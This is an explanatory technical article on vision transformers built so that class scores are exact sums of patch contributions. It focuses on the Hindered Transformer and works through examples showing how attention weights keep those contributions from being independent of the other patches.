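# Vision transformers whose predictions are exact sums of patch contributions: how they work and what they cost in accuracy

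## What would it take to divide a vision transformer's decision among image patches?

A vision transformer is a neural network that cuts an image into equal squares (patches), turns each patch into a vector of numbers, mixes those vectors over a series of layers, and then computes a score for every class it has learned. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied the transformer, by then the usual architecture for language, to images with as few changes as possible. The design is now a common basis for image classifiers and for systems that handle images and text together.

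People who rely on an image classifier often want to know which part of an image produced its answer. A network may label a photograph of a heron correctly because of the beak, or because the herons in its training pictures usually stood among reeds. The most direct explanation would assign each patch a number so that the numbers add up exactly to the class score. A standard vision transformer doesn't directly provide these numbers, because every layer passes information between patches. Some architectures restrict this exchange so that the class score becomes a sum over patches. The clearest example is the Hindered Transformer (HiT), which Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie proposed in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

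### From pixels to a class score

ViT-Base, the smallest of the three models that Dosovitskiy and colleagues described, can divide a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. This gives 14 rows and 14 columns, or 196 patches, each containing 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. The model multiplies each patch's numbers by a learned matrix to produce a vector, which also has 768 entries. This vector is the patch's token, and it represents the patch through the rest of the network.

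Attention, the operation that will mix the tokens, does not account for their order, so the model adds to each token a position embedding, a learned vector that marks one place in the grid. The model also puts an extra token, the class token (CLS), at the front of the sequence, bringing the total to 197 tokens. The class token represents no patch and starts from the same learned values for every image. It gathers information from the patches, and the model reads the class from its final state. At this point, each patch token is still a local token, meaning that it depends only on its own patch, because no information has passed between patches and the position embeddings are the same for every image.

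Twelve identical blocks follow, each with its own learned weights. If *z* stands for the whole sequence of tokens, one block computes

$$z' = z + \mathrm{MHA}(\mathrm{LN}(z)), \qquad z_{\text{next}} = z' + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z')).$$

MHA is multi-head attention, which moves information between tokens. The MLP is a small network of two linear layers with a nonlinear function, the GELU, between them. The GELU passes large positive inputs almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones close to zero. The block applies the MLP to each token separately, so this step moves nothing from one token to another. LN is LayerNorm, which takes one token at a time, subtracts the mean of its entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then rescales and shifts the result with learned values. The two plus signs are the residual connections: each step adds its output to what was there before and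 overwrites nothing. After the last block the model applies LayerNorm to the class token once more, and a linear classifier takes the dot product of the result with one learned vector per class. That product, plus a constant, is the logit, the score for a class before a softmax turns all the scores into probabilities. (Dosovitskiy and colleagues used a small MLP as the classifier during pre-training and a single linear layer afterwards. Only the linear version matters here.)

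This block's core design has hardly changed since 2020, according to *ViT-5* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026), whose own modernised model keeps the order of attention and MLP. The model uses a simpler normalisation that does not subtract the mean, a learned vector called LayerScale that rescales each step's output, rotary embeddings that add information on relative position, and four additional "register" tokens. The base-sized version reaches 84.2% accuracy on ImageNet, the standard benchmark with 1,000 classes, against 83.8% for the best earlier model of the plain type. None of these changes removes the difficulty of dividing a decision among patches. LayerScale does not add to the difficulty, because after training it is a fixed multiplication, which distributes over a sum. The registers add to it slightly, because they are further tokens that belong to no patch.

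As *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* (2026) points out, current models apply the same operations to the class token and the patch tokens, although the two have different roles. Both kinds of token therefore collect information from the patch tokens and pass through the MLP.

### Multi-head attention is a sum over tokens

Attention sounds like the place where all hope of an exact division ends. In fact its output divides cleanly.

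Consider how one attention head updates the class token. From every token *x*<sub>j</sub> (after LayerNorm) the head computes a key *k*<sub>j</sub> and a value *v*<sub>j</sub>, each by a learned linear map, and from the class token it computes a query *q* in the same way. The dot product of the query with a key gives a matching score, and a softmax over all tokens converts the scores into attention weights:

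$$a_j = \frac{\exp(q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m}\exp(q\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}.$$

Here *d* is the length of the query and key vectors, 64 in ViT-Base. The weights are positive and add up to one. The head's output is the weighted sum of the values, so each token contributes a separate term, *a*<sub>j</sub>*v*<sub>j</sub>.

ViT-Base runs twelve such heads in parallel, places their twelve outputs end to end in one vector of 768 entries, and multiplies that vector by an output matrix. The multiplication appears to blend everything together. But a matrix product of this kind splits into blocks. Cut the output matrix into twelve slabs of 64 rows, one for each head. Multiplying the long vector by the whole matrix gives the same result as multiplying each head's output by its own slab and adding up the twelve products, for the same reason that the row (*p*, *r*) times the column (*s*, *t*) equals *ps*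 + *rt*. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, used this identity to treat the heads of language models as independent and additive. Jeanneret and colleagues use it to sort the same output by token:

$$\mathrm{MHA} = b_O + \sum_{j=0}^{N} u_j, \qquad u_j = \sum_{h=1}^{H} a_j^{h}\,\bigl(x_j W_V^{h} + b_V^{h}\bigr)\,W_O^{h}.$$

The index *h* runs over the *H* heads, *j* = 0 is the class token, *N* is the number of patches, and *b*<sub>O</sub> is a constant. Each token adds one vector *u*<sub>j</sub>, and the equality is exact for any number of heads.

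The vector *u*<sub>j</sub> differs from the attention weight, which most pictures of "where the model looks" show. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) found that BERT, a language model, gives very large attention weights to its separator tokens, which mark the ends of text segments, yet these tokens add little to the output. The transformed vectors that these weights multiply tend to be short, so the weights and lengths partly cancel (their rank correlation is −0.69). In a classifier, even a long *u*<sub>j</sub> can add nothing to a class's logit, because the logit depends on the dot product of *u*<sub>j</sub> with the class's vector, which is zero when the two are at right angles.

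The residual connections extend the sum from one layer to the whole network. Since every step only adds to the class token, its final state equals its starting state plus everything that the layers added on the way:

$$z_{\text{final}} = z_{\text{start}} + \sum_{l}\Bigl(b_O^{l} + \sum_{j} u_j^{l}\Bigr) + \sum_{l} m^{l},$$

where *m*<sup>l</sup> is what the MLP of layer *l* added to the class token. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, unrolled the image encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, in just this way. In ViT-Base the formula has 12 × 197 = 2,364 attention terms and 12 MLP terms, apart from the starting value and the constants.

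The last LayerNorm sits between this sum and the classifier, and it divides by a standard deviation, which is not a linear operation. Gandelsman and colleagues run the model on the image, record the mean and standard deviation, and hold them fixed. LayerNorm then only multiplies by known factors and adds a known constant. The researchers apply the factors to every term and split the constant equally among the attention terms, so the terms add up to the model's real output for that image.

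### Where the division fails

So the logit of an ordinary vision transformer is already an exact sum, and most of its terms are indexed by patch. There are two problems with adding up each patch's terms across the layers and treating the totals as an explanation.

Because patch tokens attend to one another, *u*<sub>j</sub> comes from a local token only in the first block. From the second block on, token *j* has already received values from every other token, so its index identifies only a position in the grid. How much this matters depends on how far the attention reaches. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some heads in the lowest layers attend to most of the image, while others attend mostly to nearby patches, and that the average distance grows with depth. Suppose, for example, that patch A carries six units of evidence for a class and patch B carries none. One round of attention with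 equal weights, ignoring residual connections, puts three units into each token. The contributions still sum to exactly six, but half of the score is now assigned to B.

In large vision transformers, a sum over patch tokens can omit most of what forms the output, because the omitted part sits in tokens that don't correspond to any patch. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, use the name "patch integration assumption" for the common belief that the class token is a weighted average of local patch features. Earlier work on the DINOv2 family of vision transformers had found that large models use the tokens of uninformative patches to store information about the whole image. A patch of blank sky can then receive a lot of attention that has nothing to do with the sky. Register tokens provide storage outside the patch grid, which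 makes the attention maps much cleaner. Lappe and Giese tested whether these cleaner maps also account for the output. In four DINOv2 models with registers, from 21 million to 1.1 billion parameters, they let the class token attend only to patch tokens in the last layer and compared the result with the unrestricted output. The match was close to perfect for the two smaller models but broke down for the two larger ones. For one image in the largest model, the two output vectors were almost at right angles (a cosine similarity of −0.0092), though the paper cautions that not every image shows so wide a gap.

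The other obstacle is the MLP on the class token. The class token already holds a mixture of many patches when it reaches the MLP, and a nonlinear function of a mixture does not split into one function per patch. For example, a hidden unit might compute max(0, *a* + *b* − 1), where *a* is 1 if the image contains a long beak and *b* is 1 if it contains long legs. The unit outputs 1 when both are present and 0 when only one is. Crediting half of that 1 to the beak is sensible but only a convention, because the unit responds to the combination. Each term *m*<sup>l</sup> in the unrolled sum poses this problem once for each of the 3,072 hidden units in a ViT-Base MLP.

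The same MLP causes no problem when it acts on a local token, because if its input depends on only one patch, so does its output, however nonlinear the function is. The problem comes from mixing patches before applying the nonlinearity, so a designer who wants patch contributions can keep the MLPs as long as they act before the patches are mixed.

Gandelsman and colleagues measured the direct effect of the MLP terms by replacing all of them at once with their averages over the ImageNet validation images, which removes any information specific to the image being classified. Accuracy fell from 77.95% to 76.30% in the largest CLIP model they tested and from 70.22% to 67.04% in the smallest, so little of CLIP's decision comes directly from the MLPs. The test does not remove their indirect influence, however. What an MLP adds to the class token also changes the queries of later layers, and what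 it adds to the patch tokens changes later keys and values. For these models, the mixing among patch tokens looks like a more serious obstacle than the MLP terms.

### Exact, local, region-faithful

A claim that a model's decision "is a sum of patch contributions" can mean three things of very different strength.

The weakest requirement is that the contributions add up exactly to the logit. Any linear classifier on a sum of vectors meets it, since the dot product of a class vector *w* with *u*<sub>1</sub> + *u*<sub>2</sub> is *w*·*u*<sub>1</sub> + *w*·*u*<sub>2</sub>, wherever *u*<sub>1</sub> and *u*<sub>2</sub> came from. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, used this property well before vision transformers existed. They worked with convolutional networks, which slide small learned filters across an image. They replaced the dense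 layers at the end of such a network with a sum of the last feature vectors over all positions, followed by a linear classifier. The class score then equals the sum of a "class activation map", which has one number per position. In most of their networks, the change lowered accuracy by only one or two percentage points. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, objected that the features in such a map come from the whole image, so its relation to the pixels underneath is unclear. Crediting each of 196 patches with an equal share of any model's logit also gives an exact sum, but it doesn't show which patches influenced the prediction.

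A stronger claim is that each vector in the sum comes from a token that holds only local information, which rules out the toy case where evidence from patch A appeared at patch B. Jeanneret and colleagues build on this condition, since it makes the output of attention a weighted sum of local data. But the weights still come from a softmax over all the tokens. Suppose an image has two patches with equal matching scores, so that each gets a weight of one half, and the value vector of patch A is worth 4 units to the class. Patch A contributes 2. If patch B is replaced with another whose exponentiated score is three times as large, the weights become one quarter and three quarters. Patch A then contributes only 1, although its pixels, token and value vector haven't changed. Elhage and colleagues draw the same distinction for language models. Once the attention weight is set, a token's effect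 on the output depends on that token alone, but the softmax that sets the weight depends on every token the head can attend to. A final LayerNorm on the class token adds a similar dependence, because it divides every contribution by the standard deviation of the summed vector.

The strongest claim is that a patch's whole contribution, including its weight, depends on that patch alone. In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) call an attribution region-faithful if the model computes the evidence credited to a region, which may be a single patch or a larger part of an object, from that region alone. They check existing classifiers by encoding each region with all other patch tokens removed. Softmax attention over the whole image fails the condition even when each token encodes only its own patch.

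BagNet, a convolutional network built by Brendel and Bethge, meets this condition. It computes each feature vector from a small square of the image, 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide depending on the version. It then applies the same linear classifier to each vector and averages the scores over all the squares. Every square has the same fixed weight in the average, so the rest of the image cannot change a square's contribution. One testable consequence is that when alterations to an image lie further apart than the width of a square, the total change in the logit must equal the sum of the changes that each alteration causes by itself.

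With such a model, we can trace errors to specific parts of the image, which an exact sum alone would not allow. Brendel and Bethge found that their networks often recognise the tench, a large fish, by human fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers are often photographed holding their catch. BagNet scores each square separately, so the evidence in those squares came from the fingers and not from a fish elsewhere in the picture.

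This design prevents BagNet from taking account of how parts fit together. The BagNet paper gives the example of an image containing only five unconnected wheels, which would carry more evidence for "bike" than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle. Even so, with squares 33 pixels wide, the correct class is among BagNet's five highest scores for 87.6% of ImageNet images. With squares 17 pixels wide, the figure is 80.5%, about the level of AlexNet, the network that began the deep-learning era in image recognition. Region-faithfulness is therefore attainable on a hard benchmark, at least for a convolutional network that gives up all interaction between distant parts. The same restriction could hurt a transformer more, because its attention layers are designed to let distant parts interact.

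### Explanations built in and explanations added later

Researchers usually distinguish post-hoc explanations from models that are interpretable by design. A post-hoc explanation is computed for a model that was trained without regard to it. A model is interpretable by design if its explanation can be read from its own computation of the prediction. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) is the best-known statement of this distinction, and it argues that people should build interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. Experience with attention maps gives this argument some support. *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026) reviews experiments on language tasks in which researchers replaced a model's attention weights with very different ones and its prediction barely changed. It also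 describes attention rollout, a popular post-hoc method that multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers to trace information back to the input. When applied to vision transformers, rollout ignores the effects of nonlinear activations and produces noisy maps that look much the same for every class.

But you can tell little about which of the three properties an explanation has from whether it was built into the model or added after training. Gandelsman and colleagues decomposed CLIP after it was trained, and their terms add up exactly. A class activation map is taken directly from the network's own calculation of the score, but its vectors may still depend on the entire image. A model that is interpretable by design guarantees the properties its architecture enforces, and in a vision transformer those depend on which connections between tokens the designer has removed.

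## How does the Hindered Transformer keep patches apart?

The Hindered Transformer (HiT) has no attention step for its patch tokens, and only the class token gathers information from distant parts of the image. Jeanneret and colleagues presented HiT in 2025 at a workshop on explainable AI at CVPR, a computer vision conference. They kept the rest of the design close to an ordinary vision transformer. HiT-Base has 12 layers, 12 attention heads and tokens of 768 entries, like ViT-Base. HiT-Small also has 12 layers, with 6 heads and tokens of 384 entries.

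### What HiT removes from a transformer block

In an ordinary block, a patch's token can take in information from other patches either by attending to their tokens directly or by attending to the class token, which already holds a mixture of many patches. Blocking only direct attention would still let patches mix through the class token. HiT blocks both routes by letting only the class token attend.

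Jeanneret and colleagues first consider a block that changes the attention step and leaves the MLP where it was. Let *c*<sup>l</sup> stand for the class token after layer *l* and *x*<sub>j</sub><sup>l</sup> for the token of patch *j*. MHA(*c*; *x*) means that *c* supplies the query while the patch tokens *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>N</sub> supply the keys and values, after the usual LayerNorm. The block computes

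$$c' = c^{l-1} + \mathrm{MHA}^{l}(c^{l-1};\,x^{l-1}),$$

$$c^{l} = c' + \mathrm{MLP}^{l}(\mathrm{LN}(c')), \qquad x_j^{l} = x_j^{l-1} + \mathrm{MLP}^{l}(\mathrm{LN}(x_j^{l-1})).$$

The update of *x*<sub>j</sub> involves no other token. Each patch token initially depends only on its own patch's pixels and position, so it stays local through every layer. But local tokens are not enough for an exact sum over patches, because the MLP is also applied to the class token, which by then contains values from all the patches.

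HiT's final block drops this step:

$$c^{l} = c^{l-1} + \mathrm{MHA}^{l}(c^{l-1};\,x^{l-1}), \qquad x_j^{l} = x_j^{l-1} + \mathrm{MLP}^{l}(\mathrm{LN}(x_j^{l-1})).$$

Each layer of the Hindered Transformer changes the class token only by adding weighted values from the patch tokens and a constant. All nonlinear processing of image content happens within the patch tokens, before attention combines them.

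Dropping the MLP from the class token saves parameters only in the last layer, because in earlier layers the same weights still serve the patch tokens. The last layer's MLP can be removed entirely, since it would change patch tokens after the final attention step, when nothing uses them any more. Jeanneret and colleagues report that HiT-Base has 81.8 million parameters, against 86.9 million for ViT-Base, and this one MLP, with about 4.7 million, explains most of the difference. The small models have 20.8 and 22.1 million, respectively. HiT is thus about as large as ViT but has fewer connections.

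The class token also supplies no key or value of its own. If it did, each layer would feed part of the accumulated mixture back into the sum, and dividing the result among patches would require tracing that part through all the earlier layers. In HiT the class token affects later layers only through its query, which helps set the attention weights. In the first layer the query is the same for every image, because the class token starts from fixed learned values. From the second layer on, the query depends on what earlier layers added to the class token, so one patch can still influence how much weight another receives.

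The patch tokens never depend on the class token, so a program could compute and store them for all layers first, then update the class token from the stored tokens one layer at a time, and get the same result. HiT amounts to a deep network that processes each patch separately, followed by twelve steps that weight and add up what that network produced.

Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2021) had already used the idea of updating only the class token by attention, in *Going deeper with Image Transformers*, to raise accuracy. They argued that an ordinary vision transformer uses the same weights for two conflicting purposes, guiding attention among the patches and summarising the image for the classifier. Their model, CaiT, separates the two. Its patch tokens first attend to one another through a long series of blocks with no class token. The class token is added only for the last few layers, typically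 two, where it attends to itself and to the patch tokens, which no longer change.

CaiT's last layers resemble HiT's intermediate block, since the class token still passes through an MLP. But CaiT's patch tokens have already mixed by the time the class token is added, so its decision can't be divided among patches. Touvron and colleagues found that two of these layers were enough and that the first brought most of the gain. HiT uses class-token attention in all 12 layers and needs it more than CaiT does, because distant patches can't interact earlier.

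This kind of attention also takes less computation. An ordinary attention head compares each token with itself and every other token, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of tokens. With 784 patch tokens and a class token, an ordinary head makes 785 × 785 = 616,225 comparisons, while a HiT head makes 784, one for each patch token.

### The class score as a double sum

Unrolling the class token through the layers now gives

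$$c^{L} = c^{0} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} b_O^{l} + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{j=1}^{N} u_j^{l},$$

where *L* is the number of layers and *u*<sub>j</sub><sup>l</sup> is, as before, the vector that patch token *j* adds to the class token in layer *l*, summed over the heads. Unlike the sum that Gandelsman and colleagues obtained for CLIP, this one has no MLP terms and no attention terms for the class token itself.

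The classifier turns these vectors into numbers. If *w*<sub>k</sub> is the learned vector for class *k* and *β*<sub>k</sub> the constant that goes with it, the logit is

$$s_k = w_k\cdot c^{L} + \beta_k = B_k + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{j=1}^{N} w_k\cdot u_j^{l}, \qquad B_k = w_k\cdot\Bigl(c^{0}+\sum_{l} b_O^{l}\Bigr)+\beta_k.$$

Each dot product *w*<sub>k</sub>·*u*<sub>j</sub><sup>l</sup> is the contribution of one patch token in one layer. It is negative when the patch counts against the class. The equality would still hold with a final LayerNorm if one held its statistics fixed, as Gandelsman and colleagues do for CLIP.

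The remaining term, *B*<sub>k</sub>, collects the starting value of the class token and the biases. It comes from no patch and is the same for every image. Jeanneret and colleagues spread it evenly, so that each patch receives *B*<sub>k</sub>/*N* and the contributions still add up to the whole logit. This choice is arbitrary but mostly harmless, because it shifts every contribution in an image by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged. However, it can change the sign of a small contribution, so a value just above zero is weak evidence that the patch itself raised the logit.

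For example, suppose a network has two layers and an image has two patches, one showing a heron's beak and the other reeds. In the first layer, each patch has an attention weight of 0.5, and their value vectors are worth 2 and 0 units to the class "heron". In the second layer, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the values are worth 5 and −1. The constant is 0.2.

| | Beak | Reeds | Layer total |
|---|---|---|---|
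| Layer 1 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Layer 2 | 4.0 | −0.2 | 3.8 |
| Share of the constant | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Patch total | 5.1 | −0.1 | 5.0 |

Each column total is one patch's share of the logit of 5.0, and each row total is one layer's share. HiT's explanation of a real image is a larger version of this table. The column totals, placed back on the grid of patches, form a saliency map, where brightness shows how much each patch contributed.

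Every value vector includes a learned bias, which attention multiplies by the patch's weight. Since the weights of each head add up to one, these biases together add the same amount for every image, just as the constants do. The formula above leaves them inside *u*<sub>j</sub><sup>l</sup>, so a patch with a high attention weight receives more of this fixed amount, whatever it shows. Moving them into *B*<sub>k</sub> would give the same logit but slightly different contributions, so even in a network as restricted as this one, there can be more than one way to split a logit into an exact sum.

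The vectors *u*<sub>j</sub><sup>l</sup> do not depend on the class, so once the network has processed an image, their dot products with any class's *w*<sub>k</sub> give a map for that class. Replacing *w*<sub>k</sub> with the heron's vector minus the stork's gives a map of how much each patch contributes to the difference between the "heron" and "stork" logits, and these contributions add up exactly to that difference. Probabilities cannot be divided among patches in this way, because the softmax that produces them is nonlinear.

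### Pooling neighbouring tokens

A network that follows these rules strictly can't recognise any pattern larger than one patch before the class token adds up the patches' contributions. HiT relaxes the rules with token pooling, which replaces each two-by-two block of neighbouring tokens with their average at layers 4 and 8. This raises HiT-Base's accuracy on ImageNet by about 3.5 percentage points.

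HiT starts with patches 8 pixels wide, compared with 16 for ViT-Base. Jeanneret and colleagues took their training code and much of their setup from *DeiT III* (Touvron, Cord and Jégou, 2022), which uses images of 224 by 224 pixels by default. At that size, HiT starts with a grid of 28 by 28 tokens.

| Part of the network | Patch tokens | Area under each token | Share of its contribution that each patch under it receives |
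|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 28 × 28 = 784 | 8 × 8 pixels | all |
| Middle third | 14 × 14 = 196 | 16 × 16 pixels | 1/4 |
| Last third | 7 × 7 = 49 | 32 × 32 pixels | 1/16 |

In the middle of the network, a token covers the same area as a patch in ViT-Base, and towards the end it covers four times that area. If four layers use each grid size, the double sum has 4 × (784 + 196 + 49) = 4,116 terms, or an average of 343 tokens per layer, compared with 196 patch tokens in every layer of ViT-Base. HiT's MLPs therefore process about 1.75 times as many tokens, which offsets part of the computation it saves on attention.

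After pooling, a token is no longer strictly local, because it combines four patches and later sixteen. But the pooled blocks do not overlap, so each patch belongs to exactly one token at every stage. Jeanneret and colleagues also tried pooling with a 3×3 convolution with stride 2. Its windows overlap, which lets information spread between blocks, and they judged that this compromised the explanation.

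The map still needs a value for each of the original 784 patches, so HiT has to pass the contribution of a pooled token down to the patches under it. It divides the contribution equally. This is the transpose of averaging: where the forward step takes a quarter of each of four tokens, the backward step returns a quarter of the contribution to each. Two poolings give each patch a quarter of a quarter. If *p*<sub>l</sub>(*i*) is the token that covers patch *i* in layer *l*, and *n*<sub>l</sub> is the number of patches under that token (1, 4 or 16), the total contribution of patch *i* to class *k* is

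$$C_k(i) = \frac{B_k}{N} + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac{1}{n_l}\; w_k\cdot u^{l}_{p_l(i)},$$

with *N* = 784. Summed over all the patches, this gives back the logit exactly.

Within a block, though, dividing a token's contribution equally among its patches is a convention. Suppose a heron's beak lies inside a single 8-pixel patch, and the other 15 patches in the same 32-pixel square show only water. In one late layer, the token for the whole square contributes 1.6 to "heron", so each of the 16 patches receives 0.1. In one middle layer, the token that covers the beak and three patches of water contributes 0.8, so each of these four receives 0.2. In one early layer, the beak's own token contributes 0.3. If the square contributes nothing else, the beak patch ends up with 0.6, the three patches that share its middle-layer token with 0.3 each, and the other twelve with 0.1 each. These values add up to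 2.7, the total that the tokens contributed. The map shows a bright point that fades outwards, but the brightness over the water comes entirely from the equal division.

The network's computation provides no better rule. Averaging is linear, so immediately after pooling one could still separate the four parts of a token. The next MLP applies a nonlinear function to the average, after which no exact separation is possible. This difficulty led Jeanneret and colleagues to remove the MLP from the class token, but here pooling confines it to squares of 16 and then 32 pixels. For contributions from the last third of the network, the smallest unit to which the sum assigns a definite value is the 32-pixel square, which is almost as wide as BagNet's largest squares.

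Jeanneret and colleagues also trained HiT without pooling. Every term in the double sum then belongs to one patch, so no term has to be divided equally among patches. The resulting maps are visibly finer, but the accuracy is lower.

### Which layers contribute

Summing each layer's terms over all the patches shows how much of the logit enters the class token at that layer. Jeanneret and colleagues computed these sums on four image datasets, including ImageNet, and found that most of the logit comes from the last layers. The final layer contributes more than any other on every dataset except ImageNet. In models without pooling, the last layers still contribute the most, but the last three seem roughly equally important.

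A layer can contribute a lot to a logit without affecting the decision. If a layer added 3 units to the logits of all 1,000 classes, removing it would leave every prediction and probability unchanged. Jeanneret and colleagues therefore also tested how the layers affect accuracy on ImageNet. They left out one layer at a time, then kept only one layer at a time, and finally removed or added layers cumulatively. Leaving out a layer shows how accurate the model is without it, while keeping only that layer shows how accurate the model is with it alone. The two tests can disagree when layers carry the same evidence, because removing any one of them then has little effect, and the cumulative tests help to reveal such overlap. Both with and without pooling, accuracy depended mainly on the late layers, which agrees with the layer contributions.

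Gandelsman and colleagues found a similar concentration in ordinary vision transformers. Accuracy hardly changed when they replaced the direct effects of all but the last four attention layers of CLIP with averages over many images, but it fell drastically when they replaced the direct effects of the last four as well. An early attention layer in CLIP can still affect the prediction indirectly, by changing the patch tokens that later layers use. HiT's attention layers do not change the patch tokens and can influence later layers only through the class token's query, so a layer's contribution captures more of its total influence than it does in CLIP.

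Jeanneret and colleagues conclude that most of the discriminative features are in the final layers, and they present the layer contributions as a way to understand the inner layers without linear probing, which means training a simple classifier on the tokens of one layer to find out what information they hold. Unlike a probe, a layer contribution shows where evidence entered the class token, which may be long after the network computed it. Residual connections carry whatever an early MLP adds to a patch token forward to all the later layers, so if the third MLP detects a beak and the class token picks this up in layer 12, the whole contribution goes to layer 12. The first layers would contribute little in any case, because in layer 1 the class token attends to patch tokens that no MLP has processed, and their values are linear functions of the pixels apart from the LayerNorm.

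## Does a patch's contribution depend on the other patches?

Each patch's contribution in HiT depends on the other patches, because it contains an attention weight that depends on them. So although the contributions add up exactly to the logit, removing a patch with a contribution of 1.0 won't necessarily lower the logit by 1.0, and can even raise it. People often read explanations as if removing a feature with a contribution of φ should lower the output by φ, an assumption that Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) spell out in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*.

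### Removing one patch

Suppose a model has a single attention layer with one head, and an image has three patches with attention weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. If the patches' values are worth 2, 1 and 1 units to the class, the output, ignoring constants, is 1.0 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5.

Without the first patch, the other two receive equal attention weights, and the output is 1.0. Removing the first patch lowers the output by only 0.5, although it contributed 1.0. If the second patch is removed instead, the first and third receive weights of two thirds and one third, and the output rises to about 1.67, even though the second patch's contribution was positive.

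| Patch | Weight | Value | Contribution | Output without the patch | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Second | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.67 | −0.17 |
| Third | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.67 | −0.17 |

The contributions add up to 1.5, as they must. The drops add up to about 0.17.

The general rule takes one line of algebra. Let *a* be the patch's weight, *v* its value and *y* the output. The other patches together contribute *y* − *av*, and their weights add up to 1 − *a*. Removing the patch takes its term out of the softmax's denominator, which divides each remaining weight by 1 − *a*. The new output is (*y* − *av*)/(1 − *a*), so the drop is

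$$y-\frac{y-av}{1-a}=\frac{a\,(v-y)}{1-a}.$$

Leemann and colleagues derive the same expression in an appendix. The expression's sign depends on whether *v* is larger than *y*, while the sign of the contribution *av* depends only on *v*. This is because an attention head computes a weighted average, which rises when a below-average value is removed.

A patch's contribution exceeds the drop in output when it is removed by *a* × *y*<sub>−</sub>, where *a* is the patch's share of the attention and *y*<sub>−</sub> is the output without the patch. This is how much the other patches' total contribution shrinks when the patch is present. In the example, the first patch receives half the attention, which reduces the other patches' total contribution from 1.0 to 0.5. This reduction of 0.5 is the difference between the first patch's contribution and the drop.

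In a real image, 784 patches share the attention and most weights are tiny, so the difference between a patch's contribution and the effect of removing it is small in absolute terms. But the contributions shrink at the same rate, so the difference is not negligible relative to them. Suppose every patch shows the same blue sky and has a weight of 1/784 and a value of 3. Each patch then contributes 3/784, but removing any one of them doesn't change the prediction.

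The ranking of patches can also be wrong. With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 and values of 2, 5 and 1, the contributions are 1.2, 1.0 and 0.2, and the output is 2.4. The first patch would be the brightest on a saliency map, but removing it raises the output to 3.0, while removing the second lowers it to 1.75.

With several heads, the rule applies to each head separately, and the total drop is the sum of the heads' drops. In HiT's first layer, this sum is exactly the change in the layer's contribution to the logit, because the query there is the same for every image.

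### What a contribution does measure

"Removing a patch" is ambiguous. Painting a patch black leaves its token in the sequence, with its own value and a key that may still draw attention. If the black patch has the same matching score as the original, the attention weights don't change, and the output falls by *a*(*v* − *v*′), where *v*′ is the black patch's value. This equals the original patch's contribution, *av*, if *v*′ is zero.

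A patch's contribution in one layer is therefore the amount by which the layer's output would fall if the patch's value became zero and all the attention weights stayed the same. It may be impossible to produce this change to the network's internal state by painting over the patch in the image.

Leaving the token out avoids having to choose a replacement. *Explaining Through Transformer Input Sampling* (Englebert, 2023) does this to explain ordinary vision transformers. Because a transformer can process a varying number of tokens, the method can test the effect of patches by running the model on a sample of them. The formula for the drop describes this kind of removal.

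Another advantage of drops over contributions is that drops do not depend on how one accounts for the learned bias in the value vectors. Suppose this bias adds 1 unit to all three values in the first example, making them 3, 2 and 2. The output becomes 2.5 and the contributions become 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5, but the drops are still 0.5, −0.17 and −0.17 because *v* − *y* has not changed.

These effects take unusually little computation in HiT. In the version without pooling, removing a patch leaves the keys and values of all the other patches unchanged in every layer, so a program that has stored them only needs to repeat the class token's updates. Doing this for each of 784 patches takes about as many query-key comparisons as one pass of ordinary attention over the whole image. In an ordinary vision transformer, each removal changes the remaining patch tokens from the first layer on, so the program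 has to run the network again. HiT could therefore provide a map of exact removal effects alongside its map of contributions.

### Influence through the query

From the second layer on, the formula no longer gives the full effect of removing a patch, because the removal can also change the class token's query, which changes the matching scores of all the other patches.

Suppose an image shows a heron's beak, its legs and some water, and the second layer gives them weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Only the legs have a value for "heron", worth 5 units, so the layer adds 3.0 to the logit, all of it credited to the legs. If removing the beak only took it out of the softmax, the legs' weight would rise to 0.75 and the layer would add 3.75. But suppose the first layer had used information from the beak to shift the query towards other parts of a bird. Without the beak, the query matches the legs less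 well, their weight falls to 0.3, and the layer adds only 1.5.

In this layer the beak contributes zero, although removing it lowers the output by 1.5 units. The exact sum assigns the whole effect to the legs because their value enters the class token. The beak's column could still show a contribution from the first layer, but that number measures only what the beak's value added there, not its later influence on attention. HiT is therefore not region-faithful, even without pooling.

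### Why one score per token is not enough

Leemann and colleagues prove a more general result about transformers and additive models. An additive model gives each token a score and adds the scores up:

$$F(t_1,\dots,t_n)=b+\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i(t_i).$$

Here *b* is a constant, and the score *w*<sub>i</sub> may depend on the token's position. The researchers study two-class text classifiers, and *F* is the difference between the two logits. They prove that no single-layer transformer can compute such a function for all sequences up to a given length, except in trivial cases where the output is constant or depends only on the first token.

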